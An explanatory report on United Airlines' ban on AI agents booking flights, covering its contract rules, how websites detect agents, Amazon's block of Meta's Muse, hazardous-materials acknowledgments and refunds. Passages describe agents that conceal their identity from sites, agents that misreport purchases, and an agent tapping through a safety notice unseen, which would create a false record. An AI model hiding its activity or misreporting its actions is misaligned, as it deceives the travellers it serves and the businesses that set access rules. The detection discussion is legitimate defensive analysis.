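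On united.com, an agent may not fill in the forms even if the customer presses the last button, because by then the agent has already searched the site and handled the booking. Some of the coverage could mislead travellers on this point. Colhoun, relaying Aviation Business News, writes that United now requires "human intervention to complete checkout and check-in", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the customer only has to press the last button. If the agent did the same on a travel agency's site, it would be arguable whether the agent or the customer "made" the ticket, but relying on that argument would be risky because United can cancel the ticket before the question is settled.

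United could have written a narrower rule that allowed purchases the customer had approved. This would have prevented many unintended purchases, but it would also have allowed Muse, which Meta says already asks for approval before it buys anything. United would have had to take Meta's word that the customer had approved. Requiring approval also wouldn't address the credentials the agent uses to log in, and customers can approve more than they realize, as Matt Robb discovered after choosing "always allow" on Facebook Marketplace.

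Still, the case for the ban is weaker when a traveller watches an agent in a browser on their own computer and checks the airports and dates before each click, because the risk is fairly small. United's rules treat that traveller the same as one who hands over a password and leaves the agent unsupervised.

### Searching for fares

United's website terms require agents to have written permission to search united.com. Under United's FAQ, a tool is unauthorised if it searches or collects information on the site without that permission. Small reported, however, that Muse and Dots could still compare fares there.

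The confusion probably comes from the difference between the contract and the website terms. The contract's definition of an AI Agent includes software that searches for flights, but Rule 6.J.6 prohibits only making, changing or servicing a ticket and buying things. Someone who read the contract without the website terms would conclude that searching is still allowed everywhere. This may have happened at news.at, which tells readers they can search and compare with any tool and lists the contract and the press release, but not the website terms, among its sources. Small may also have meant that agents are still able to browse the site, which could well be true, since United hasn't explained how it would recognise them.

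The distinction affects the penalty. Suppose Muse finds a fare on united.com and the customer then buys the ticket without its help. The search broke the website terms, and United may block Muse for it. But Muse didn't make, change or service the ticket, so Rules 6.J.6 and 5.H, as worded, don't seem to apply, and the reservation should be safe.

Travellers can avoid the problem by searching somewhere else. Islands gives two examples of AI search tools that the FAQ still allows: Flight Deals on Google Flights, which uses Google's Gemini model, and AI Mode on the comparison site Kayak. Customers then have to book the flight themselves, and United advises them to check the flight details on its website first.

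### Travel agencies

United's FAQ separately bars travel agencies and booking platforms from letting another company's AI agent search for, book or later change a customer's United trip. An agency therefore can't get around the ban by giving Muse a direct connection to its booking system. The FAQ's instruction is stricter than Rule 6.J.6 because it also covers searching.

Agencies need United's permission to use their own AI tools. Colhoun points out that access to United's flights isn't enough, so even an agency that has sold United tickets for decades must ask before letting an AI tool sell them.

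It isn't entirely clear which AI tools need United's permission. Jolyen, in *United Airlines Blocks AI Agents From Booking Flights Over Security Risks*, cites Business Travel News as saying the requirement applies to AI assistants used "for booking or servicing". Search Engine Journal says it applies to agencies' "own third-party AI tools", which sounds like software an agency buys from a supplier, and mentions no exception for tools that only search. Colhoun refers simply to agencies' own AI tools. Kayak can offer AI search through its AI Mode without asking United if the requirement covers only booking and servicing, but needs permission if it covers every AI tool. An agency in doubt would be wise to ask United, particularly if its tool can change a reservation.

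The agency's customers carry some of the risk. Rule 5.H concerns how someone made or changed the booking, and the contract's definition includes agents that act on a passenger's behalf. A traveller could therefore lose a reservation because an agency used an unapproved tool, even if the traveller thought a person was handling the trip. News.at advises choosing an agency that doesn't use AI agents, though most customers would have to ask the agency to find out.

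### Six cases

The rules give fairly clear answers in most ordinary situations:

| Situation | Does United allow it? | Where the answer comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot helps plan a trip without opening united.com or the app | Yes | FAQ |
| Muse searches united.com for fares | No | Website terms |
| A browser's built-in agent books on united.com while the traveller approves each click | No | Website terms and Rule 6.J.6 |
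| A screen reader reads united.com aloud to a customer | Yes | Exemption for assistive technology |
| A travel agency's own AI tool books a United flight | Only with United's permission | FAQ |
| An AI agent booked a flight on 10 November | Yes, the booking stands | FAQ |

United encourages travellers to ask chatbots for travel ideas. Burg reports United's example of a safe request, which is asking for destinations in a particular region at a time of year when the traveller can avoid large crowds. It is less clear whether a traveller may copy three fares from united.com into a chatbot and ask which is the best value. The ban on using United's data to ground a model might cover this if read literally. But the list of forbidden uses ends with "or otherwise develop", which suggests that the ban is meant for companies that build AI systems, and United seems unlikely to pursue a customer for asking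 advice.

Muse needs permission to use united.com, even if it only looks at fares and never logs in. Running the same search on Google Flights doesn't break United's website terms, although Google may have its own rules. If Muse then buys the United ticket from an online travel agency, the purchase breaks Rule 6.J.6.

The terms exempt a standard browser operated by a person, so a traveller can still book a flight by hand in a browser that has an AI agent. The exemption ends when the agent starts to search or fill in forms. Ordinary autofill, which enters a saved name and address when the customer clicks on a form, is presumably still part of a standard browser. But autofill also does some of the customer's work, and "partial autonomy" is a vague phrase, so the boundary could become hard to draw as browser makers add more AI.

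A screen reader reads out what is on the page and leaves the decisions to the customer, so it raises none of United's concerns. It is less clear what would happen if a blind customer asked an AI agent to complete the whole booking because the form was difficult to use. The agent would be serving as an accessibility aid, but it would also be doing what the terms forbid. It would help if United settled this in its FAQ, since some of the people with the most to gain from agents are those who find websites hardest to use.

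An agency needs United's permission to use its own AI tool, whether or not the customer approved of the tool or knew about it. The safest time to get permission is before the first booking. An agency employee who asks a chatbot to suggest sights near the hotel is probably outside the rule, because the chatbot isn't searching for or handling United travel.

United promises in its FAQ that it won't cancel a booking made before 11 November on the grounds that an AI agent made it. According to news.at, the old conditions apply to tickets issued before that date. The first statement depends on when the booking was made and the second on when the ticket was issued. If a traveller's agent reserved a seat late on 10 November through an agency that issued the ticket the next morning, the FAQ's promise would seem to protect that booking.

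The promise doesn't allow the agent to keep managing the trip. If it returns to united.com to change the seat, it needs written permission like any other agent. Rule 5.H might not apply to the change if the old contract still governs the ticket, but travellers can avoid the question by changing the seat themselves.

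## How a website can tell an agent from a person

United can block an agent or cancel its bookings only if it recognises the agent. According to the Wall Street Journal, United says its systems can distinguish between bookings by individuals, travel agencies and AI agents. It hasn't said how, and Search Engine Journal found nothing about detection in United's press release, FAQ, website terms or contract.

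An airline can't easily tell an agent from a person because its servers receive only page requests and some technical details, and an agent using a normal browser sends much the same requests as a customer. Some agents give a name, and some companies sign their agents' requests so that a site can check who runs them. Without a name or signature, the airline has to infer whether a visitor is an agent from the network, the browser and the visitor's behaviour.

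### Declared names and robots.txt

A browser or other program normally sends a user-agent string, a short label for the software, with each request. If an agent's name appears there, the airline's servers can refuse the request. The label is good evidence that the visitor is an agent, since nobody has a reason to label an ordinary browser as one. It's weaker evidence of whose agent it is, because the software's maker chooses the text and nothing in it proves it's true.

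A visitor's failure to identify itself as an agent is weak evidence that it is a person. In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon accused the company of deliberately configuring Comet not to identify the agent's activity in Amazon's store. Muse doesn't identify itself. Meta wrote on launch day that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", though according to Search Engine Journal, the passage was about how using Muse can affect the ads a person sees. Muse uses an up-to-date browser based on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google Chrome, so a website records what looks like an ordinary customer's visit.

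Companies that make agents also have a reason not to have them identify themselves. United has approved no outside agents, so an agent that identified itself on united.com today would gain nothing and would probably be refused.

Website owners can also list these names in robots.txt, though United's file still didn't list any AI agents on 14 November. Adding names wouldn't have helped much against Muse, because Meta's documentation lists five automated visitors and Muse isn't one of them.

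Amazon has used this approach extensively. When Search Engine Journal checked Amazon's file on 22 September, it contained instructions for 99 named visitors to stay off the entire site. These included three of Meta's five, as well as GoogleAgent-Shopping and GoogleAgent-Mariner. By the time of Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Amazon had added ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information. But Amazon still could not write an entry for Muse.

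A robots.txt file can include general rules for visitors it doesn't name. Amazon uses these to ask visitors to keep out of its cart, sign-in and account pages, which would rule out most of what Muse does there. United could write similar rules to make its position clearer to developers, but they wouldn't block a visitor whose software doesn't read or follow them. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* makes the same point about Amazon's entries for ChatGPT bots, which it says are not legally binding.

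Amazon says its crawlers honour robots.txt, but they may rely on a copy up to 30 days old, and if they can't fetch the file they behave as if it didn't exist. Companies also disagree about whether the file covers an agent acting for one person. According to a Search Engine Journal headline, OpenAI says it "may not apply" to ChatGPT's fetch bot. That view has some logic, because robots.txt was meant for crawlers that collect pages in bulk, not for a customer who wants one fare.

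### Signed requests

A website can use a cryptographic signature to check that a request comes from the company it names. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. For each request, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature from details such as the website's address and the time. The website checks the signature with the published key. Only someone with the secret key could have produced a valid signature. Because the signature covers the time, a copied request soon stops working. A standards project called Web Bot Auth applies this method to crawlers and agents.

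If United ever approves an agent, a signature would let it admit that agent and refuse an impostor using the same name. The signature would also identify the company for United to call when something goes wrong.

However, a valid signature from Meta would prove only that the request came through Meta's system. It wouldn't prove that the customer wanted the ticket. It might not even prove that the agent pressed the button, because a Muse user can also type into the agent's cloud browser. That matters because United's terms allow a person, but not an agent, to operate a standard browser.

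Signatures also can't reveal agents that don't use them. Customers' browsers don't sign their requests this way, so an unsigned visit could come from a person or an agent. An airline that refused every unsigned visit would turn away nearly all its customers.

### Networks, browsers and behaviour

Each request arrives from an internet address, and public records usually show which organisation controls it. A home broadband address suggests a person, while a data centre address suggests a program. Some companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, so a website can check whether a program using a crawler's name is connecting from one of them.

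Checking the address works better for some agents than for others. Muse runs in a data centre, but Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and connection, so its address looks ordinary.

People can also look like programs. Many travellers use a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another company's servers, and some employers route their staff's browsing through a data centre. A commenter on Pizza in Motion's *United Is Shutting Down Searches For Paid Tickets On Their Own Website* (2024) complained that some sites treat VPN traffic as suspicious and others block it, though changing the VPN's apparent location sometimes fixed the problem. One comment can't show how often this happens, but it's a familiar annoyance, and an airline should expect a lot of it because its customers travel.

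A website can also usually check the browser's version, language and screen size, along with some facts about the computer. If thousands of supposedly unrelated customers have the same unusual combination of these details, they may be copies of one system. But a company that gives all its employees the same laptop could produce a similar pattern.

Behaviour is the least certain evidence. A site can record how quickly a visitor types, how the pointer moves and how long each page stays open. Some agents in Bain's booking tests kept repeating the same steps, which would have made them fairly conspicuous, but some people also do this when they can't get a date calendar to work. Agents will presumably make fewer of these mistakes as they get better at booking, so this clue will become less useful.

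An unusually high number of searches can expose services that track fares or look for good uses of miles, because they query airlines' systems over and over. Kasada, which sells bot detection, says airlines traditionally watched the ratio of searches to bookings. That ratio was in the hundreds in the early days of internet travel, rose to thousands with price-comparison sites, and can now reach tens of thousands or more. A personal agent that looks up one trip and buys it barely affects the ratio.

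Detection systems typically combine many of these clues into a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it acts. A lower threshold catches more agents but also flags more people.

### Amazon's block of Muse

Amazon's block of Meta's AI assistant, Muse, is the best-documented case of a company recognising an agent that doesn't identify itself. The block began on the night of 20 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported it that night on the technology news site GeekWire.

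Shoppers who sent Muse to amazon.com saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions. The notice appeared as a series of pop-ups, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times.

Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said applications that buy from other businesses for their customers should "operate openly" and respect those businesses' decisions on whether to take part. Hendrickson said food-delivery apps and online travel agencies normally work this way, with the seller opting in. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) reported that the two companies were still talking and that Amazon would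 not comment on possible legal action.

Besides its accusation about stored credentials, Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the store and that Muse "doesn't identify itself when it browses". It called Muse "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require an agent to include a line of identifying text in its requests.

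Amazon's complaint about identification is reasonable in itself, and Meta could easily add the missing line, but that probably wouldn't get Muse back into the store. Amazon's terms also confine agents to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that identified itself and stayed within those parts could look at products but couldn't log in to buy them.

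Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep Muse out. It launched its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026. It also earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and much of that depends on people looking at its pages. Amazon's Buy for Me feature, which shops on other brands' sites, does identify itself, but it lets brands opt out rather than requiring them to opt in, which Hendrickson called standard.

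Neither Amazon nor GeekWire has said how Amazon recognised Muse. In the Perplexity case, Amazon told the court that it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a human user's. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, whereas Muse runs in the cloud, so Amazon may have recognised Muse by the network it connected from. Amazon could also have used Muse and noted the traits of its browser. Both explanations are guesses, and Search Engine Journal cautions that other websites can't assume they could do the same until Amazon explains its method.

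Amazon also has not published how many Muse visits it misses, or how many ordinary shoppers have seen the notice by mistake. The block shows that a large company can recognise at least some visits by a cloud agent that does not identify itself. United may well be able to do the same, but it would probably find an agent in a customer's own browser much harder to spot.

### Bookings through travel agencies

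United can easily tell an agency's booking from one made on its own website, because the agency sends it through a separate connection and identifies itself in order to sell tickets. It's much harder to tell whether an AI agent used the agency to book.

When someone books through an online travel agency, they visit the agency's website, and the agency's software sends United a structured message with the flights, the passengers' names and the payment. United doesn't see the customer's browser or internet address, or how anyone filled in the form. Software sends the message whether a traveller, an agency employee or an AI agent chose the flight, so United can learn little from signs of automation about who chose it.

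United therefore depends heavily on travel agencies to detect AI agents, or to label the bookings that the agencies' own AI tools make. An agency has little commercial reason to look hard for AI agents, since it earns money from their bookings too. This could be a large gap in the ban, because Bain found that AI models often send travellers to agencies and that AI agents have more success booking there.

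### False alarms

Even a detector that is right almost every time can flag far more people than agents if agents are rare. The following figures are assumptions, not measurements of United's system. Suppose that an AI agent makes 1 booking in 10,000, and that a detector catches 95% of those bookings and wrongly flags 0.1% of the bookings people make themselves. A million bookings would then divide like this:

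| | Made by agents | Made by people | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All bookings | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 998,900 | about 998,905 |

The detector misses only five agents and correctly identifies 99.9% of people. But people made more than nine in ten of the bookings it flags, because they far outnumber agents.

Agents may be even rarer than this. The Uber figures from Engadget cover meals and rides, not flights, but at that rate the same detector would find one or two agents in a million bookings and wrongly flag about 1,000 people. If agents made 1 booking in 100, it would flag about 9,500 agents and 990 people, so most flags would be correct.

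The same arithmetic applies to United's own count of agent bookings, which was relatively low, according to the Journal report relayed by Travel Noire. The count may miss agents that pass for people, but it could also include false alarms. The detector in the example would count 1,095 agent bookings when there were only 100. But if United flags very few bookings, it can't be flagging many people by mistake. It may have set a cautious threshold and accepted that it will miss more agents.

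The harm from a false alarm depends on what United does next. If it blocks a visit before payment, a customer flagged by mistake sees a notice and can try again or call. If it cancels a ticket without notice, as its contract allows, the customer may find out at the airport, when the remaining seats cost more. One booking can also cover a whole family. In the example, cancelling every flagged booking would take tickets from about 1,000 customers who had followed the rules and 95 who hadn't.

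For automatic cancellation to be even roughly fair, the detector would have to be far more accurate. If agents make 1 in 10,000 bookings, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000 for even half the flags to be correct. For 99% to be correct, it would have to fall to about 1 in a million. United could avoid much of the harm by contacting flagged customers before cancelling their bookings. It hasn't said whether an employee reviews flagged bookings, or how customers could prove they made a booking themselves.

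These errors would affect some people more than others. Many blind customers move through a page with the keyboard and a screen reader, so a detector that relies on pointer movements may flag their visits as suspicious. Someone who controls a computer by voice, or with a single switch, may fill in forms in an unusually regular way. Agents can use the same accessibility features, as Muse did when it read another app on an Apple laptop.

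Suppose, again for illustration, that 10,000 of the million bookings come from people who use assistive technology, and that the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, ten times the general rate. It would flag 100 of these customers, slightly more than the agents it caught. United's terms expressly allow screen readers, but that exemption helps only if the detector can recognise a screen reader or United asks the customer before cancelling the ticket.

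## What federal rules require of the passenger

United gave one example of a federal rule that an AI agent could break, the requirement that passengers acknowledge at check-in that their bags hold no banned items. United was almost certainly referring to section 175.25 of the federal hazardous-materials regulations, which covers what airlines must tell passengers about dangerous goods. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of DOT, writes the rule and the FAA oversees compliance, according to a Federal Register notice on govinfo. That would explain why United mentioned both the FAA and DOT.

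The rule requires less of passengers than United suggested. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, passengers acknowledge that "they have been presented with" information about forbidden materials. The rule doesn't require them to declare what is in their bags, though an airline can ask them to.

The duty also falls on the airline. A customer who lets Muse tap through the notice doesn't violate section 175.25, but United might if its system issues boarding passes to people who never saw the notice. United therefore has a legitimate interest in whether the customer or an AI agent taps through it.

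### Notices at purchase and check-in

The airline has to repeat the information at several points:

| Step | What the airline must show | Must the passenger acknowledge it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for flights | Nothing | No |
| Buying a ticket | Information about forbidden hazardous materials | Yes, where passengers can buy without another person's involvement |
| Checking in | The same information again | Yes, where passengers can check in without another person's involvement |
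| At the airport | The information with pictures or other visual examples, at ticket desks, bag drops and boarding areas | No |

The condition about another person refers to how the airline sells the ticket. The acknowledgment applies on united.com, where travellers can buy by themselves, but not at a staffed ticket counter.

The rule also requires an acknowledgment at purchase, so an agent that leaves check-in to the traveller still has to handle a notice when it buys the ticket. Engadget wrote that letting an agent complete a booking could violate federal rules. That claim goes beyond United's example but has some basis in the rule's text.

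If an airline can't practically show the information at purchase, it may present it another way before it issues the boarding pass. An email to the passenger might be enough. The passenger should then see the notice again at check-in and at the airport.

This rule doesn't help United justify a ban on agents that only compare fares on united.com or change a seat on an existing ticket, because they never reach a step where the rule requires a notice. United may have other reasons to keep such agents out.

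### Acknowledging for someone else

People have long booked flights and checked in for one another. A daughter gets her father's boarding pass, an assistant handles an executive's trip, and one parent taps through the notice for a family of five. They may not know what is in the other travelers' suitcases.

Regulators used to expressly allow someone else to acknowledge the restrictions for the passenger. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), check-in could go ahead once "the passenger or a person acting on the passenger's behalf" had indicated an understanding of them. PHMSA's *Interpretation Response #11-0228* (2012) had already confirmed that another person could also do this at purchase, after a trade group asked whether one person could respond for everyone on a charter flight.

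Under the same letter, an airline could rely on travel sites such as Expedia and Orbitz to show passengers the notice, but the airline remained responsible if a site failed to do so. For telephone sales, PHMSA thought a simplified statement might be enough, and perhaps preferable to reading out the full text. But it insisted on separate acknowledgments at purchase and check-in, calling the repetition "intentional".

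The agency dropped the wording about a person acting for the passenger when it rewrote the rule in 2017. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Harmonization With International Standards* (2017) explains that technology had kept outpacing the old version, which the agency considered "unduly prescriptive". The new version specifies what airlines' notification systems must achieve and leaves the details to each airline, which describes them in its manual.

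The rule probably still lets a relative or assistant acknowledge the notice for a passenger, as the daughter would for her father. Read strictly, the current text no longer allows this, because it mentions only the passenger, and the 2012 letter interpreted wording that no longer exists. But PHMSA gave no sign that it wanted to end such a common practice, and its stated aim was to give airlines more flexibility.

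### Whether an agent can acknowledge the notice

The 2017 change made the rule easier for software to satisfy in one way and harder in another. The old rule required someone to indicate that they understood the restrictions, which would be odd for software to do. The current rule requires only an acknowledgment that the passenger has seen the information. But under its wording, the passenger makes that acknowledgment, and Muse is not the passenger.

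It would be hard to argue that Muse takes the daughter's place. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court treated an agent as a tool, not a person. If that view applies to this rule, the passenger is still checking in without another person's involvement and must still give an acknowledgment.

Much depends on how the agent handles the notice. If Muse stops at that screen, shows the passenger the full notice in the chat, and continues only after the passenger replies that they have read it, then the passenger has acknowledged the notice and the agent has only passed on the answer. This seems to satisfy the purpose of the rule and quite possibly its wording. If Muse instead taps the box while the passenger is asleep, the passenger hasn't seen the notice, and United's record of an acknowledgment is false.

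United's argument is therefore fairly strong against an agent that checks a passenger in unattended. Shem Malmquist's warning to Burg also applies, because it covered "statements" that an agent makes and a passenger later disowns. If a battery catches fire in the hold, an airline would much rather have an acknowledgment from the passenger than from software.

But United could deal with this without a ban by stopping the agent at the notice and sending the passenger a separate message to confirm. An agent with control of the passenger's phone might answer that message too, but a relative holding the phone could already do the same.

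The rule's origins also suggest that regulators cared mostly about passengers seeing the information. FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2013) traces the acknowledgments to a British proposal at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air travel. The proposal responded to the move from paper tickets to online sales and was meant to ensure that passengers saw the information without having to click a link. An agent that hides the notice would defeat that purpose more thoroughly than a link does.

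Airlines can reasonably disagree about what the rule allows. When PHMSA proposed the 2017 text, the trade group that had sent the earlier questions objected that different FAA regions might approve different requirements for different airlines. PHMSA replied that the FAA intended to publish guidance. Delta is subject to the same rule as United, and Travel Noire reports that Delta lets properly authenticated AI tools complete certain bookings, with customers responsible for authorising them. Delta's policy suggests that the rule doesn't force an airline to ban agents, though it doesn't prove that agents comply.

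DOT, the FAA and PHMSA don't appear to have said publicly whether an AI agent may book or check in for a passenger, and press reports on the ban don't quote a regulator. United could ask PHMSA for a written interpretation, as the trade group did.

United spoke of regulations in the plural, so it may have had others in mind. One candidate is the FAA's exit row rule, which reserves those seats for people able and willing to help in an evacuation. An agent could wrongly confirm that its user qualifies, but the crew has to check the people in those seats before the plane leaves the gate, so the airline doesn't depend on what someone clicked when choosing a seat.

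### Prices, fees and extras

DOT also regulates how airlines and ticket agents sell tickets. Advertised fares must include all mandatory taxes and fees. Sellers must disclose baggage charges and may not add optional extras, such as insurance, unless the customer selects them. An AI agent that skips the insurance offer therefore shouldn't buy a policy, though one that misreads the page could select the insurance by mistake.

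These rules assume that the customer is looking at the seller's page. If an agent reads the page instead, the airline can disclose everything correctly and the traveller may still not learn that the fare excludes a carry-on bag. That is a good reason for the agent to show its user the conditions before paying. The airline has still complied with the disclosure rules, which don't prohibit software from reading a price on a customer's behalf.

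United already relies on other companies to pass this information on. Nocella told a Senate committee that United gives its fee information directly to all third-party sites and travel agents that book its flights (*Nocella Testimony*). United could give the same information to an AI company.

The AI company might have duties of its own. Federal law defines ticket agents to include businesses that hold themselves out as arranging air travel, and Meta advertises that Muse can book trips. If DOT decided that this made Meta a ticket agent, Meta too would have to follow the price rules, along with a ban on undisclosed bias in airlines' and ticket agents' flight search results (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2016). If Muse then favoured an airline because of a commission, Meta would have to disclose that. Meta could argue that Muse is only a tool its customers use to buy from someone else,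 and the question remains open.

### The 24-hour rule

Travellers have some protection against an AI agent's mistakes. Since 2012, DOT has required airlines to let customers hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying, or cancel it without penalty, for at least 24 hours. Airlines can choose which option to offer, and United offers free cancellation. The rule covers only tickets booked at least a week before departure and directly with the airline, so travel agencies can set their own policies.

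Suppose an agent buys a nonrefundable ticket to Lansing instead of Los Angeles at 9 p.m. on Tuesday, 1 December 2026. Whether the traveller can get the money back under the rule depends on the details:

| Departure | Seller | When the traveller notices | Free cancellation under the federal rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 December | United | 8 a.m. on 2 December | Yes, until 9 p.m. that day |
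| 18 December | United | 8 a.m. on 3 December | No, the 24 hours have passed |
| 7 December | United | 9:05 p.m. on 1 December | No, departure is less than a week away |
| 18 December | Online travel agency | 8 a.m. on 2 December | No, though the agency may offer it |

The 24 hours start when the agent makes the reservation, even if the traveller doesn't know about it yet, so the rule is much less useful if the agent misreports what it bought or doesn't report the purchase. Agents also seem likely to send some customers to travel agencies, as Bain found with AI models, and those customers would lose the federal right without choosing to.

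Cancelling doesn't restore the fare the traveller wanted either. If the Los Angeles flight cost $300 on Tuesday night and $420 on Wednesday morning, a traveller who gets a full refund for the Lansing ticket still pays $120 more to fly to Los Angeles.

Still, the rule gives anyone who uses an agent a reason to read the airline's own confirmation on the day it arrives, as a simple precaution. The traveller doesn't have to explain why they are cancelling, which is convenient when the true reason is that an AI agent made the booking, because telling United could put the reservation at risk under Rule 5.H.

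### Refunds when United cancels

The federal refund rule doesn't clearly cover a passenger when United cancels a booking made by an AI agent. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order of Dismissal* (2026), in a complaint against United, a passenger is owed a refund on a nonrefundable ticket only when the airline cancels the flight, or significantly delays or changes it, and the passenger turns down the alternatives. The airline itself must pay the refund if it is the merchant of record, generally the business that charged the customer's card.

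That complaint arose after United moved Tzvi Silver from a nonstop flight between Tel Aviv and Newark to a route through Munich that took more than five hours longer. He refused the new route and got a refund. DOT noted that he was entitled to refuse "for any reason or no reason".

If United cancels one passenger's reservation because Muse bought the ticket, the plane still flies on schedule, so United hasn't cancelled or changed the flight in the ordinary sense. A refundable ticket should still be refundable under its own terms. A passenger with a nonrefundable ticket would have to rely on United's contract or a broader federal law.

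When United cancels a mistake fare, a ticket it accidentally sold at or near zero, it promises to "refund all amounts paid", according to contract language quoted by AirlineGeeks (2023). The Points Guy's *Uh oh* (2023) adds that United will cover reasonable expenses the customer incurred by relying on the ticket, such as a nonrefundable hotel room, and that DOT policy has required this since 2015. Coverage of the AI ban by Travel Noire and news.at mentions cancellation but no similar promise.

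United has been harsher with bookings it considers improper, and it counts agent-made bookings among these. In the same 2023 revision, it warned that people who book delayed flights to claim compensation could lose their miles and flight credits, and even be banned from flying with United. Those people are trying to get money out of the airline, but a traveller whose agent pays the full fare isn't, so the mistake-fare policy seems the fairer model.

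The broader law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices by airlines and ticket agents, and DOT can enforce it even where no specific refund rule applies. DOT generally considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that harm. Keeping $600 for a seat that United refuses to provide and can resell looks like substantial harm.

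United would probably answer that customers can avoid the harm by not using an agent. That argument is decent when the customer knew about the ban and weaker when they didn't. It fails completely when United's detector mistakes a person for an agent, or when a travel agency uses an AI tool without telling the customer, because those passengers had no reasonable way to protect themselves.

United may well refund these tickets anyway, since keeping the money would invite complaints for little gain. If it does owe a refund, its *Our United Customer Commitment* sets a target of seven business days for credit cards and 20 for cash or cheques. The refund might still not cover a replacement ticket bought at the last minute.

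A passenger who has to fight for a refund can expect to wait months. Silver filed his formal complaint in October 2025, and DOT dismissed it in June 2026, partly because United had already refunded him and partly because his other accusations concerned a court case in Israel.

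## Who stands between the airline and the traveller

Scott Kirby gave United's commercial reason the day before the ban. "To be honest, I don't want to create another middleman," he said at an event in Chicago, according to iDNES.cz's *Letenky přes AI?*, which retells the Wall Street Journal's report. Small writes that Kirby also framed the decision as a question of who owns the customer relationship. Kirby isn't against AI in general, and boasted of having used it to build himself a sports betting app.

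United already has several middlemen, and it pays for most of the business they bring.

### How a ticket reaches its buyer

Customers buy directly from United on united.com or in its app. Travel agencies mostly find United's fares through a global distribution system, a reservation network that collects many airlines' schedules and prices and sends bookings back to them. Travelport runs one of these networks. Online agencies such as Expedia sell tickets through their websites. Price-comparison sites such as Kayak and Google Flights typically show fares and then send customers to an airline or agency to pay.

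| Where the customer starts | What the sale costs the airline | Who offers seats, bags and the loyalty programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The airline's site or app | Running and advertising the site | The airline |
| A travel agency using a reservation network | A network fee, and sometimes a commission | The agency, if its software shows them |
| An online travel agency | Similar fees, depending on the contract | The agency, which may also be selling its own hotels and insurance |
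| A price-comparison site | Often a fee for the click or the sale | Whoever takes the payment |

Airlines rarely publish what they pay, so it's hard to put a figure on each row. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, described online agencies as "a channel that has a cost, which jetblue.com does not", CNA reported. That slightly exaggerates the difference, because a website needs staff and servers, but JetBlue doesn't owe another company a fee for each ticket it sells there.

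An airline can also lose sales when someone else handles the booking. After a customer picks a flight, the airline tries to sell them extra legroom, a checked bag or a credit card that earns miles. The industry calls this income ancillary revenue, and it is growing twice as fast as airlines' overall revenue, according to a September headline on PhocusWire. Loyalty programmes bring in more, largely because banks buy miles to give to their cardholders. United's loyalty revenue rose 17% in the third quarter of 2026, as fast as its total revenue, according to United Airlines' *United Delivers Record 17% Revenue Growth in Q3* (2026).

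An airline can sell through a middleman and still offer extras. United Airlines (2025) announced a deal with Travelport that uses New Distribution Capability, a newer standard that lets airlines send agencies their own offers as well as the bare fare. Under the deal, Travelport's booking tool for companies will eventually let travellers join MileagePlus and pool unused travel credits.

The Business Times' *Last to board* points out that both the older networks and the newer standard require approvals and commercial relationships. Travelport has therefore negotiated terms with United. Meta has negotiated none, but Muse can still sell a United ticket by filling in the form on united.com.

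### What an agent could change

Suppose a family of four in Denver tells an AI agent that they want to fly to Lisbon in May for up to $700 each, and that Madrid would also do. The AI company now knows their budget, dates and second choice. United may see only an order for four tickets, or nothing if the agent picks another airline.

Rafat Ali, who runs the travel-industry publication Skift, argues that personal agents could become the real threat to travel companies' control over how they sell. The agent would take over the customer relationship and collect the evidence of what people want before a travel company saw the booking. The travel company would keep the "plumbing", such as issuing tickets and dealing with problems.

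Kirby has built United's strategy on that relationship. In Stratechery's *An Interview with United CEO Scott Kirby About Tech Transformation*, he divides the market into brand-loyal customers and people who treat a flight as a commodity and look for the cheapest one. United has gone after the first group, partly with an app he considers better than any other airline's. It spent several hundred million dollars moving off old mainframe systems so it could build tools like this. If agents did the booking, the app would still explain delays on the day of travel, but it would have less influence on which airline customers chose because they wouldn't be using it to book.

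The agent would also see the offers instead of the customer. An agent told to find the lowest price will presumably decline the extra legroom and the credit card. This would cost United money, though some of that money comes from customers who didn't much want what they bought. But an agent could also sell more than the website does. If it knows its user is very tall, it might suggest an extra-legroom seat the user would have overlooked.

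Aviation Daily (2026) reported that Glenn Hollister, United's vice-president of sales strategy, called AI a "frenemy" at a conference in Miami on 3 June, five months before the ban. He said that today's sales channels often reduce airlines to a comparison of fares, and that AI could present premium products and bundles better. But if agents came to control shopping and booking, airlines could lose influence over prices, extras and loyalty.

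Hollister told airlines not to "give away the keys to the kingdom", arguing that many hotel companies had given online travel agencies too much power decades ago because they wanted quick sales. In his view, airlines are protected by data that outsiders can't get without permission, such as inventory and loyalty records. He said that reservation networks, online agencies and technology suppliers were asking for more of this data than United had ever given them.

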